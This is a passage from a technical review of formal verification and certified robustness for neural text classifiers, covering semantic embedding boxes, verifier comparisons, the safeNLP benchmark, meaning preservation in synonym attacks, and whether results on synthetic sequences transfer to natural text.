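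The proof covers only the small network. Nobody has proved that a typo keeps the encoder's output inside a verified region, so the certificate, unlike a synonym certificate, does not cover a list of edits in advance. Instead, the user has to run the encoder on each incoming sentence and check whether the resulting vector lies in a verified region, where the network's label is guaranteed.

Casadio and colleagues compare several kinds of region. The simplest is a cube around one sentence, in which each of the 30 numbers may change by up to ε. Its shape does not reflect how people rephrase sentences. The alternative is the smallest box that contains a sentence and its variants, built like the synonym boxes of Jia and colleagues but for whole sentences.

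Upright boxes fit badly when the variants lie along a diagonal, so ANTONIO first rotates the axes towards the directions in which the vectors vary most. Suppose four variants have the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The upright box around them is 3 by 3, with an area of 9. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the smallest box is about 4.24 by 1.41, with an area of 6. The convex hull, which is the tightest convex shape, would fit better still, but the computation it requires for p points in 30 dimensions grows roughly as p¹⁵.

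The extra training is adversarial training. A search starts at a sentence's vector and moves step by step in the direction that increases the network's loss, without leaving the region. The network then trains on the vectors that the search finds. Unlike training on interval bounds, adversarial training gives no guarantee of robustness by itself.

The verifier provides the guarantee. ERAN propagates linear bounds through the network and is incomplete, meaning it can fail to verify a region that is safe. Marabou is complete for ReLU networks, so when it fails to verify a region, either it ran out of time or the region contains a vector that the network misclassifies. But that vector may not be the embedding of any sentence, and the encoder cannot be inverted to check.

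### What the measures count

Three measures describe the result. *Verifiability* is the share of regions for which the verifier finds a proof. *Generalisability* is the share of a set of test embeddings V that lie in at least one of the regions S₁, …, S_l:

|V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |V|

*Embedding error* is the share of regions that contain at least one embedding of a sentence from another class.

The experiments use two datasets. The Medical safety dataset has 2,917 questions that people wrote on Reddit, 1,417 of them medical. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 sentences. After two of its labels are merged, half of the sentences are questions that a chatbot should answer by saying it is not human. The sentences come from a grammar, crowd workers and existing sources, but Casadio and colleagues do not give the share of each.

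The embeddings used to test generalisability, by contrast, all come from program-generated variants of the same training sentences around which ANTONIO drew the regions. A higher score therefore means that the regions contain more output from similar programs. Casadio and colleagues do not report how many of the held-out original sentences fall inside the regions, which would answer this section's question more directly.

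### Larger regions catch more and are harder to verify

The table shows the trade-off for a network with ordinary training. Polyjuice is a language model that rewrites sentences.

| Data | Regions | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | – | 2.0% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Boxes around word-level variants | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
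| R-U-A-Robot | One box for the whole class | 0.0% | – | 50.9% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.9% | – | 0.1% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical | Boxes around Polyjuice rewrites | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| Medical | One box for the whole class | 0.0% | – | 37.1% |

On the Medical data, ERAN verified almost 98 percent of the smallest cubes, but these contained only 10 of 11,209 variants. Reporting verifiability alone would therefore make them look successful. A single box around the whole class contains the most variants but is practically impossible to verify. Even that box misses about half of the R-U-A-Robot variants, because ANTONIO had to shrink it until it contained no sentences from the other class.

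Boxes around actual variants do better than cubes. On the Medical data, the Polyjuice boxes and the larger cubes contain almost the same share of variants, but ERAN verified ten times as many of the boxes, even though the boxes' average volume is about 200 times larger. This suggests that a region's shape, as well as its size, affects whether it can be verified. Part of the tenfold difference comes from ERAN's loose bounds, since Marabou verified 62 percent of the boxes and 38 percent of the cubes.

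The last column counts every region, whether or not the verifier succeeded. Casadio and colleagues call it encouraging that verified boxes contain up to 47.7 percent of new sentences, but with ordinary training, Marabou verified only 11.7 percent of those boxes, so the share of variants with a guarantee must have been much lower than 47.7 percent.

Training on the regions helped a great deal. The table gives the share of boxes that Marabou verified.

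| Training | R-U-A-Robot, word-level boxes | Medical, Polyjuice boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 61.6% |
| With the variants as extra examples | 11.3% | 38.2% |
| Adversarial, in cubes with ε = 0.05 | 41.9% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial, in the boxes themselves | 45.1% | 82.2% |

Accuracy on unaltered test sentences stayed between 92 and 95 percent throughout. Casadio and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the semantic boxes was the key to successful training. The results in the Polyjuice column support this, but on the R-U-A-Robot word-level boxes, training in plain cubes accounted for 30 of the 33 points gained. On the other kinds of Medical box, it came within two to four points of the best result.

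The choice of verifier can matter even more. On the same rotated boxes for the best Medical network, α,β-CROWN verified 88.4 percent, Marabou 82.2 percent, ERAN 57.4 percent and CORA 29.1 percent. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branching. Marabou is complete, so it must not have finished on the boxes that only α,β-CROWN verified. CORA verified 55.7 percent when it used zonotopes instead of boxes.

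### Checking the variants

A second study used Vicuna instead of Polyjuice and mixed its rewrites with typos and word-level changes, giving up to 16 variants per sentence. A filter removed variants whose embedding pointed in too different a direction from the original's (a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less). In this study, generalisability counts only the verified boxes.

| Data | Training | Boxes verified | Variants in verified boxes |
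|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Ordinary | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Adversarial | 15.9% | 19.0% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Adversarial, filtered variants | 21.9% | 21.7% |
| Medical | Ordinary | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Medical | Adversarial | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| Medical | Adversarial, filtered variants | 73.5% | 70.6% |

The two columns are nearly equal, probably because Casadio and colleagues define the test variants in the same way as the variants used to build the boxes, and the two sets appear to contain the same sentences. If they do, each variant lies in its own box by construction, so generalisability can hardly differ from verifiability, and the second column contains almost no information about new sentences.

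Larger encoders did worse. With a 2.7-billion-parameter encoder, Marabou verified at most 12 percent of the R-U-A-Robot boxes and 25 percent of the Medical boxes. These boxes were more than 50 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those built with Sentence-BERT, so a better language model does not necessarily produce regions that are easier to verify.

Embedding error was low. At most 3 of 3,400 R-U-A-Robot boxes contained a sentence from the wrong class, and no Medical box did. The counts seem to cover only verified boxes. If so, the highest error rate among verified boxes is about 1 percent, or one of the roughly 87 R-U-A-Robot boxes that Marabou verified after ordinary training. One of the wrong-class sentences was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", which differs little in form from "Are you a robot?"

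This check covers only variants of negative sentences, however, and relies on the assumption that every variant of a positive sentence is still positive. Two annotators tested that assumption on 290 sentence pairs. They judged that 20 and 24 percent of Vicuna's R-U-A-Robot rewrites had lost the label, compared with 1 and 5 percent of the rule-based variants. If a fifth of the rewrites are wrong and the errors are independent, about 59 percent of boxes with four rewrites contain at least one sentence of the wrong class, and the embedding error would not reflect this.

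The annotators often disagreed about which variants had changed class (their agreement score for labels was 0.29, where 1 is perfect), so these percentages are rough. Still, some rewrites are plainly not what a patient would type. For example, Vicuna turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" The cosine filter removed a third of the R-U-A-Robot rewrites, but Casadio and colleagues did not check with annotators whether it removed the right ones.

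### The safeNLP benchmark

Casadio and three coauthors turned this work into safeNLP, a set of test problems for the annual contest of neural network verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 contest describes safeNLP, the only one of that year's 25 benchmarks about classifying sentences. The benchmark has two networks of about 4,000 parameters, one for each dataset. The task in each problem is to determine whether a network assigns every vector in one box to the positive class. The organisers used 1,080 randomly drawn boxes and allowed 20 seconds for each, which together reach the contest's six-hour limit.

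Scores on safeNLP compare verifiers and do not measure how robust the classifiers are. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100, and the others are scaled to match. A verifier could therefore score 100 on a classifier that fails in every box. The counterexample can be any vector in the box, including one that does not come from a sentence.

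All seven tools in the contest entered safeNLP. One of them, SobolBox, samples points and reports that a property holds without proving it, so even a correct answer on this benchmark is not always a certificate. α,β-CROWN won the contest, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT, but the ranking combines all the benchmarks, most of which concern images or control systems. The 82 percent that Marabou achieved on the Medical data and the 88 percent that α,β-CROWN achieved are more informative about how many boxes around sentences a verifier can certify.

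The benchmark also leaves out the encoder, which is thousands of times larger than the network being verified. Progress on safeNLP would make certifying boxes faster, but it wouldn't establish whether those boxes contain the sentences people write.

### Do word substitutes keep the meaning?

Synonym certificates avoid part of this problem because they start from a list of actual words. The region contains every text the list allows, so the only uncertainty is how good the list is. Much of the evidence on this comes from human ratings of attack outputs.

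In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether two attacks preserved the meaning of a passage. They proposed 4 as the minimum for a valid attack, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and a genetic attack 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike", and a classifier that changes its prediction after that edit is arguably not making an error.

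*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports a similar survey of crowd workers, who tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning. This held for all the attacks in the study, whether or not the workers saw the surrounding text.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the substitutes that the attack PWWS takes from WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms by sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits, but "urge" belongs to a different sense of "recommend". PWWS replaced 26,600 words in news texts, and only 20.2 percent of the substitutes matched the sense of the original, while 75.4 percent belonged to another sense.

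They also examined neighbours in the kind of adjusted embeddings that Jia and colleagues used. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, WordNet listed on average 0.22 as synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 as synonyms in another sense. About 1.6 were other forms of the same word, and 27.2 were none of these. The adjustment did keep out antonyms.

These figures probably understate the quality of the certified synonym sets. WordNet's lists are narrow, and a word can be a fair substitute without being on them. The program that assigned word senses will also have made mistakes. Jia and colleagues take at most eight neighbours instead of 30, and filter them with a language model. The attack studies overrepresent bad substitutes, because an attack keeps the substitutions that fool the classifier, and bad ones are more likely to do that. Their ratings therefore do not describe a typical member of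 a perturbation set. But a certificate has to hold for the worst member, so a few bad substitutes can prevent certification.

Morris and colleagues restricted TextFooler's substitutions by raising the similarity thresholds until people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved, and by adding a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0 to 13.9 percent on IMDB reviews and from 93.2 to 5.3 percent on Yelp reviews. When they removed only the stricter threshold for word similarity, the IMDB rate rose back to 87.1 percent. Much of BERT's apparent weakness thus depended on substitutes that readers would not accept.

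Certificates are still useful here because an attack does not try every variant. A stricter synonym list would also give smaller boxes, which are easier to certify. Certified training may lose some accuracy because it covers words that are not synonyms. Testing this would require repeating the training with lists that people had checked.

The right list of substitutions also depends on the task. Replacing "good" with "best" doesn't change whether a film review is positive, but Casadio and colleagues note that it can change whether one sentence follows from another, which a network must judge on SNLI.

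### Negation, mixed feelings and sarcasm

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) object more broadly in *The King is Naked* that even a perfect synonym list covers only word-for-word changes. A network that is robust around "the movie was good" may also classify "the film was nice" correctly, but this doesn't guarantee that it will classify "an enjoyable thriller" correctly. They argue that researchers took their notion of robustness from image recognition, where a small change in pixel values is a small change in the picture, and that this notion fits language poorly.

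Their alternative is semantic robustness. A linguistic rule, such as "negate the sentiment", turns a text into a set of new texts whose correct labels are known. If the network's normal performance on the task is p and its performance on a new text is p′, the network is robust to the rule when

average of p′ ≥ p − τ

for a small tolerance τ. The correct label may change under the rule, and the network is supposed to change its answer with it. A certificate of the usual kind cannot express this, because it proves that the answer stays the same.

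La Malfa and Kwiatkowska test this with templates such as "This [category] movie is not [very] [bad]", where each bracket stands for a list of words. With ten words per slot, this template gives 1,000 sentences, few enough to run a classifier on all of them. The other two rules produce mixed-sentiment reviews and sarcastic reviews. The researchers compare the results with sentences from an existing collection that people had gathered or written to show the same phenomena.

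They trained 20 networks of each type on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, then trained others with interval bound propagation (IBP). The networks trained without IBP reached about 90 percent on the SST-2 test set, but only 38 to 56 percent on the templates, where guessing would give about 50. The table shows accuracies in percent before and after IBP training with ε = 0.01. "Dense" is a plain network that takes the whole sentence as input.

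| Phenomenon and network | Templates, ordinary | Templates, IBP | Collected, ordinary | Collected, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, dense | 40.3 | 42.5 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Negation, CNN | 37.5 | 47.2 | 45.5 | 43.2 |
| Mixed sentiment, dense | 47.1 | 28.2 | 69.8 | 70.7 |
| Mixed sentiment, CNN | 47.6 | 44.9 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Sarcasm, dense | 51.4 | 44.1 | 71.3 | 52.2 |
| Sarcasm, CNN | 48.0 | 16.5 | 30.7 | 15.9 |

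La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that IBP training does not make networks robust to simple linguistic rules and sometimes makes them worse. This summarizes their results fairly, except that the CNN's accuracy on negation templates rose by a statistically significant 10 points. Even then, it only reached about the level of guessing, and it did not rise on the collected sentences. The CNN's sarcasm figures varied too much between training runs to support strong conclusions.

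The experiment is less damaging to the certified text classifiers in the earlier sections than it may appear. The embeddings span about 3.17, so a cube with an ε of 0.01 may well contain no second word. These networks did not train on synonym boxes, and none of the IBP-trained ones was an LSTM. There is little reason to expect such training to teach a network about negation. But the results do rule out the idea that robustness to small changes in the vectors brings a better grasp of language.

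Training on examples of the phenomenon itself worked better, at least for some architectures. After extra training on sentences collected from people, LSTMs improved from 47.7 to 63.9 percent on negation templates and from 51.1 to 63.6 on mixed sentiment, but fell from 55.8 to 48.1 on sarcasm. CNNs and dense networks hardly improved. Without such training, BERT reached 79 percent on negation templates, 70 on mixed sentiment and 85 on sarcasm. On the collected sentences it scored 86, 60 and 71 percent, so sarcasm was its best category only on the templates.

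### What a narrow certificate is still worth

None of these objections makes a certificate false. A proof that no listed substitution changes the predicted label holds however odd some of the resulting sentences are. A poor substitute that preserves the true label makes the proof harder to obtain, but a successful proof also covers all the good substitutes. Substitutes that reverse the true label are the problem, because the network should change its prediction in response to them.

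The assumption behind the perturbation set is fairly safe for some edits. In the annotators' check, most rule-based variants kept their label, including those with typos, and misspellings usually don't change whether a film review is positive or negative. Huang and colleagues certify robustness to adjacent-key typos, which people do make. Their certificates cover only a small number of edits, a limit visible in the certificates themselves.

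The limits of a region of sentence vectors are harder to see, but we can still check whether a given sentence falls inside it. Casadio and colleagues suggest using verified boxes as a filter in front of a chatbot. If a question falls inside a box, the filter is guaranteed to recognise it and can trigger a fixed reply. The small network still classifies questions outside the boxes, but without a guarantee. For their best R-U-A-Robot network, about 78 percent of the machine-made variants fall outside the boxes, and the share for questions people type is unknown.

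## How far do results on synthetic data carry over to natural text?

"Carries over" can mean four different things here:

- **Certificate:** a proof about a synthetic sequence also holds for natural text.
- **Rate:** a verifier certifies about the same share of texts from both sources.
- **Ranking:** the verifier, network design or training method that does best on synthetic data also does best on natural text.
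- **Trend:** certified radii or rates move in the same direction on both sources as length, width or vocabulary grows.

By definition, a certificate covers only one network and one set of texts, so certificates for synthetic text don't carry over to other text. If a customer types a sentence that a template also generated, the certificate for that sentence still holds, because it doesn't depend on where the text came from. Otherwise, only the soundness of the method carries over. For example, the proof that two lines enclose tanh on an interval makes no assumption about the data. But soundness only rules out false certificates, so even a verifier that never certifies anything is sound.

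### A limit on the difference between two rates

For a fixed network, there is a simple limit on how far two certification rates can differ. Fix the verifier and the rule for building perturbation sets as well, and let A be the set of labelled texts that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. If synthetic texts follow a distribution P and natural texts a distribution Q, the two certified accuracies are P(A) and Q(A). Then

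P(A) − Q(A) = Σ over x in A of (P(x) − Q(x)) ≤ Σ over x with P(x) > Q(x) of (P(x) − Q(x))

The inequality holds because dropping negative terms and adding missing positive ones can only raise the sum. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set. It stays the same when P and Q swap places, so

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

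Suppose only three texts exist, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under P and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under Q. The distance between P and Q is 0.3, so the certified rates can differ by at most 30 percentage points. If the verifier certifies the first two texts, the rate is 80 percent under P and 50 percent under Q, which is the largest difference allowed. If it certifies only the second text, the rate is 30 percent under both.

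When the two sources share no texts, the limit allows any pair of rates, including 100 and 0 percent. This is because the set of all texts that the generator can produce has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the distance is 1. A small overlap helps little, since the distance is at least 1 − q when a share q of natural texts lies within the generator's range. If a template covers one natural text in a hundred, the guaranteed minimum for the natural rate is at most 1 percent, even with complete certification on the template.

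Whole texts from two sources are usually easy to tell apart, so the distance between the sources is usually large. If a program guesses the source of a text with accuracy a, on an equal mixture of both, the distance is at least 2a − 1. For example, the first-and-last-word sequences of Jia and colleagues are so much shorter than film reviews that length alone would almost be enough to tell them apart.

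The limit does not apply to their two results anyway, 100 percent certified accuracy on the synthetic task and 63 percent on IMDB, because they trained a separate LSTM for each. The 37-point difference therefore reflects a change of network as well as a change of data.

So a high rate on synthetic data guarantees nothing about natural text without a further assumption, although the two rates may not actually differ. Someone who already has the network and the verifier can often avoid that assumption by measuring the rate directly on a sample of natural texts. Synthetic data is mainly useful when the natural texts are too long to verify in reasonable time.

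### The same reviews with a gap

Xie and Alanwar's memory task shows how rates for fixed networks behave when the inputs change. Its layout is artificial, but each input begins with a real IMDB review of up to 512 words and keeps that review's label. In training, up to 1,024 words from software manuals fill the gap between the review and a final marker, where the network makes its prediction. In the test inputs, licence text fills the gap. The task therefore compares natural text with a rearranged version of the same text.

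Inputs without a gap are always shorter than inputs with a 1,024-word gap, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is exactly 1. Yet the certified share barely changed for minGRU-type models trained with the added loss, from 73.0 percent without a gap to 72.4 percent with one. For models with time constants capped at 128 tokens, it fell from 67.6 to 43.7 percent. Those models no longer retained the review by the end of the gap, and their ordinary accuracy was down to 52.3 percent. The certificates hold for any number of copies of a licence passage before the review, even if the attacker also replaces words in the gap.

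The same experiment shows whether the ranking of training remedies carries over from plain film reviews. The figures are averages over three training runs of the minGRU-type model. "Certified" again means certified for every number of copies.

| Training | Film reviews, certified | Memory task without a gap, certified | Memory task, accuracy after 1,024 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual schedule only | 11.1% | 8.0% | 83.0% |
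| Cap of 2,048 tokens | 35.6% | 68.1% | 81.0% |
| Cap of 128 tokens | 67.3% | 67.6% | 52.3% |
| Added loss, no cap | 71.9% | 73.0% | 78.6% |
| Added loss and cap of 512 tokens | 72.2% | 74.1% | 72.8% |

The remedies rank almost the same by certified share on both tasks. Only the caps of 128 and 2,048 tokens change places, and they are half a point apart on the memory task. The gaps between remedies did change. The cap of 2,048 tokens was 36 points behind the added loss on film reviews but only 5 points behind on the memory task. Longer training inputs are a likely reason. A channel with a time constant of 2,048 tokens builds up about 22 percent of its eventual uncertainty over 512 words and about 53 percent over 1,536, so there is more uncertainty for the training loss to reduce.

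The ranking changes when memory also counts, because only the cap of 2,048 tokens kept both certificates and memory in all three runs. Training with the added loss narrowly exceeded the 5-point limit that Xie and Alanwar set for lost memory. In two runs, having read the right review raised accuracy by 5.2 and 6.2 points less than it did with ordinary certified training. The added loss also had the highest certified share after the gap, so its failure depends a good deal on where the limit is set.

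For Mamba, the added loss caused a problem that had not appeared on film reviews. In two of three runs without a cap, accuracy was only about 60 percent even with no gap. Moving the evidence back 1,024 words, a much smaller change than switching to artificial sequences, changed which remedy looked best and whether training worked at all, even though the reviews and labels were the same.

### Verifier rankings on digits and on text

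Handwritten digits are another common substitute for text. Du and colleagues compared POPQORN and Cert-RNN on digits and on three kinds of text. The table shows the text results for simple recurrent networks with 32 units, where the attacker may change the vector of one word or character.

| Data | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | Ratio | POPQORN minutes | Cert-RNN minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
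| Film reviews | 0.0091 | 0.0207 | 2.3 | 1,342 | 40 |
| Toxic comments | 0.0190 | 0.0332 | 1.7 | 2,071 | 98 |
| Web addresses | 0.0282 | 0.0361 | 1.3 | 2,924 | 244 |

Cert-RNN gave a larger radius than POPQORN in every comparison. On digits, its radius for simple networks was 1.3 to 1.9 times as large, so both the ranking by tightness and the rough size of the gain carried over to text. The ranking by speed reversed, with POPQORN several times faster than Cert-RNN on digits and 12 to 33 times slower on text. With 32 units, POPQORN took 1.4 minutes for digits cut into 14 frames and more than 22 hours for reviews of about 22 words. Length alone is unlikely to explain this increase, and one would not have predicted it from a test on digits.

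For LSTMs on text, there is no ranking to check. POPQORN took more than 24 hours for a single word, so Du and colleagues report only Cert-RNN's radii. Ko and colleagues apply POPQORN to an LSTM that classifies questions, but they show radii for the words of individual questions and no average over a test set. In one example, the word "name" is among the three most sensitive in a question about an entity, which is plausible but doesn't measure how tight the bounds are.

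PROVER has no text results. In their speech experiments, Ryou and colleagues limit the noise in decibels relative to the loudest part of the recording. Their largest setting, −70 decibels, allows changes of about 0.03 percent of the peak. This limit has no obvious equivalent as a distance between word vectors, so PROVER's success on speech is little evidence of how well it would handle synonym substitutions.

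The ranking of network designs also differed between text and digits. On all three kinds of text, the simple network's certified radius was 2.6 to 3.7 times the LSTM's. On digits, the LSTM had the larger radius in four of the five pairs of networks with the same number of frames and units. Du and colleagues state that simple networks have larger radii than LSTMs on the same dataset, but their own digit results mostly contradict this. Their explanation is that the errors from an LSTM's products grow at every step. That would fit the results on text, where the sequences are longer, but without an attack on the same networks, it is unclear whether the LSTMs were less robust or just harder to verify.

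Training methods ranked more consistently. On digits and on all three kinds of text, training on interval bounds gave larger certified radii than two forms of adversarial training. For toxic comments, the average radius was 0.0205 with no defence, 0.0238 and 0.0258 with adversarial training, and 0.0416 with interval training. However, in the main comparison, the undefended network of the same design has a radius of 0.0332 on the same kind of comments. This unexplained difference between undefended networks is larger than either gain from adversarial training. Rankings with wide margins may well carry over, but a lead of 20 or 30 percent could come from the particular networks. Even on a single set of sentences, the ranking of POPQORN and ARC reversed when Zhang and colleagues changed how they trained the LSTM.

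### Certified radii on four natural datasets

Natural text also varies. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measures robustness on four datasets and with several embeddings. The maximal safe radius is the distance from a text to the nearest point in embedding space where the predicted label changes. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so the paper computes lower and upper bounds. POPQORN and CNN-Cert, a similar tool for convolutional networks, provide the lower bounds. A tree search for word substitutions that change the label provides the upper bounds, and a filter removes ungrammatical substitutes.

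The table compares two embeddings with 50 numbers per word. The "task-trained" embedding is learned together with the classifier and captures mainly which class a word indicates. GloVe reflects which words appear near each other in general text. Radii are for changes to a single word and are given as fractions of the largest distance within the embedding. The last two columns give the share of texts for which the search found a harmful substitution.

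| Data | Words used, at most | Radius, task-trained | Radius, GloVe | Texts broken, task-trained | Texts broken, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 100 | 0.055 | 0.018 | 6.0% | 39.7% |
| AG News stories | 49 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| SST review sentences | 25 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 52.2% | 81.1% |
| NEWS items | 14 | – | 0.001 | – | 96.5% |

With GloVe embeddings, the certified radius differs by a factor of 18 between natural datasets, so there is no single natural figure for a synthetic task to reproduce. Task-trained embeddings have three times GloVe's radius on IMDB but about half of it on AG News and SST. The certified radius and the search also give different rankings on SST, where the task-trained embedding has the smaller radius but the search broke fewer texts. Some of the variation may come from network design, since the radii come from two verifiers for two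 types of network.

The published upper bounds are less informative because La Malfa and colleagues count a failed search as the full width of the embedding. The averages, from 0.65 to 0.99, therefore mostly reflect how often the search failed. On SST with GloVe, the search succeeded for 37.4 percent of words and the average was 0.646. If each failure counts as 1, the harmful substitutes it found lie at an average distance of about 0.05, roughly seven times the average certified radius of 0.007.

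In some cases, a certified radius does guarantee robustness to word substitutions. With a task-trained embedding of only ten numbers per word, the radius for some words in IMDB reviews was large enough to cover the whole vocabulary. Replacing such a word with any other word in the vocabulary cannot change the prediction, so the guarantee doesn't need a synonym list.

### Trends with length, width and vocabulary

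Ko and colleagues cut the same digit images into 4, 7 or 14 frames and let the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. Cutting an image into more frames doesn't change the set of allowed perturbations, so the comparison isolates the effect of sequence length better than most comparisons do. The table shows the results for simple recurrent networks with 32 units.

| Frames | Certified radius | Smallest harmful change found | Ratio |
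|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 35 |

With more frames, the certified radius fell by more than half, but the attack did not fool the networks any more easily. LSTMs showed the same pattern, with ratios of 13, 16 and 32. The bounds most likely became looser, although a weaker attack on longer sequences could also contribute.

On natural text, La Malfa and colleagues report that models trained on longer inputs are *more* robust to single-word changes, because a long review contains many words that point to the same class. This is compatible with the finding for digits, because more frames divide a fixed amount of evidence into more steps, whereas a longer review usually adds evidence. In a synthetic task, the designer decides which of these happens. Extra words in the first-and-last-word task are pure distraction, so a length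 trend measured there would resemble the digit trend more than the review trend.

On pen strokes of digits, POPQORN tends to give later points larger radii. Similarly, La Malfa and colleagues find that LSTMs have the smallest radii for the first words of news texts, while convolutional networks show no such pattern. They conclude that recurrent networks really are less robust to changes in early words. But when Xie and Alanwar tested LSTMs and GRUs on film reviews, the true effect of a small change shrank with each further word the network processed, while the interval bounds on that effect grew. Early inputs may therefore get smaller radii in both strokes and text because the same kind of verifier error occurs on every dataset, not because early words matter more.

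Even on digits, results conflict on whether wider networks have larger certified radii. For simple networks with four frames, Ko and colleagues report radii of 0.0190, 0.0219 and 0.0243 with 32, 64 and 128 units. Du and colleagues used the same verifier on four-frame networks and got 0.0168 with 32 units and 0.0034 with 64. They let the attacker change only one frame, which should make the radius larger, but their radius for 64 units was less than a sixth of Ko and colleagues'. The two groups' networks, or the way they prepared the digits, must have differed in ways that outweigh any effect of width. Neither group varied the width on text.

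Embedding size has a much stronger effect. On SST, the certified radius for task-trained embeddings was 0.278 with 5 numbers per word, 0.141 with 10, 0.023 with 25, 0.004 with 50 and 0.002 with 100. The radius falls about 140-fold from the smallest embedding to the largest, and dividing by the width of the embedding could account for a factor of only about 4.5. A synthetic task with a dozen symbols can use very small embeddings, so its radii may look impressive for this reason alone.

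Vocabulary size works differently for synthetic symbols and for synonyms. Suppose a designer draws each number in a symbol's embedding at random from an interval of width 1, and the attacker may use any of V symbols. The box around a position then has an average width of

(V − 1) / (V + 1)

in each coordinate. This is 0.33 for 2 symbols, 0.82 for 10 and 0.98 for 100, so beyond a few dozen symbols, a larger vocabulary hardly changes the box. A synonym box contains at most eight neighbours and depends on how close they lie. Adding words to a natural vocabulary could even shrink it, by supplying nearer neighbours. A vocabulary trend from arbitrary substitutions therefore gives no reason to expect the same trend for synonyms.

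### Is failure more informative than success?

In *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, a report on the first BlackboxNLP workshop, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) argue that if a network design cannot learn a phenomenon from plenty of synthetic data, there is reason to doubt that it can do so from natural language. Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence, because the data may contain many examples that separate the right rule from a wrong one, and such examples may be rare in natural text.

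Failures on synthetic data also need to be interpreted with some caution, because they are a warning about natural text only to the extent that natural text requires the same ability. GRUs are much worse than LSTMs at counting symbols, because the values in a GRU's memory cells stay between −1 and 1 while those in an LSTM's can keep growing. Yet Alishahi and colleagues note that people do not usually see a large difference between the two in applications. LSTMs also generalise poorly to bracket strings longer than those in training. One explanation from the workshop is that they succeed in practice by approximating grammar well enough for most real sentences.

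This condition matters even more for certificates, because a verifier can fail on synthetic data for reasons that don't apply to natural text. For example, randomized smoothing should do badly on the first-and-last-word task but works well on spam, so it would be a mistake to reject it because of the synthetic result.

Failures caused by the network's structure are better evidence about natural text. Interval bounds failed in much the same way on Xie and Alanwar's hand-built LSTM and on their ordinarily trained LSTMs for film reviews. This result applies only to ordinary training, since Jia and colleagues could certify most reviews after training an LSTM on its bounds. A failure on synthetic data is most convincing when exhaustive checks show that the network is robust on those inputs, so the failure must come from the bounds, and when the networks for natural text will have the same design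 and training.

Successful certification on synthetic data supports much weaker conclusions about natural text than failure does. Good bounds on short strings do not imply good bounds on reviews, because errors can take many steps to build up, as they did in the box around a rotating state. Complete certification on the first-and-last-word task shows that interval bounds can be tight on a trained LSTM that has to remember something, but it does not establish the certification rate on natural text.

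The asymmetry is strongest for soundness. If exhaustive testing finds one altered string that a certificate covers and the network labels differently, then either the method or its implementation is wrong, even if the string doesn't resemble natural text. Similarly, an alternating string showed that the published LipsLev constant was too small. No one would write such a string, but certificates against insertions in news stories also need the larger constant.

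## What experiments would test the transfer?

One verification result has already failed to carry over between two tasks in the same laboratory. In an early study, Xie and Alanwar trained a GRU to predict the next character and let one character change 1,024 steps back. A zonotope with 2,048 error terms certified radii of 0.042 to 0.115. On their later GRU for film reviews, the median certified radius at that distance, with the same zonotope budget, was less than 0.004 percent of the median for an adjacent word. The studies also used different perturbations and verifier versions, and the early one covered only six texts, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

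A study of transfer should move from synthetic text to natural language in small steps. The design below is a proposal, and other researchers could reasonably choose different thresholds.

### Five kinds of text

| Texts | Source of the label | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol strings with random vectors | Automaton | – |
| Word strings | Same automaton | Real embeddings |
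| Template reviews | Same rule | Grammar and word order |
| Machine-written reviews | Sentiment requested from a language model | Free wording |
| Human reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) | People's ratings | Human authors |

The automaton keeps a score between −3 and 3, starting at 0. A positive word adds 1, a negative word subtracts 1, and "not" reverses the next opinion word. The sign of the final score is the label, and the generator discards texts that end at 0. The automaton has 14 states, because each of the seven scores can occur with or without a "not" that has yet to be applied. In "A brilliant cast, but it is not funny, though the ending is moving", the score rises to 1, falls to 0 and returns to 1, so the label is positive.

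Word strings replace each symbol in the symbol strings with an English word, so only the vectors change. Templates keep the opinion words and negations in order and add grammatical text around them. Machine-written reviews can't be matched one-to-one in this way, because vocabulary, syntax and the way of expressing an opinion all change together. If most of the difference appears at this step, a further dataset, such as templates paraphrased by a language model, could help locate its source.

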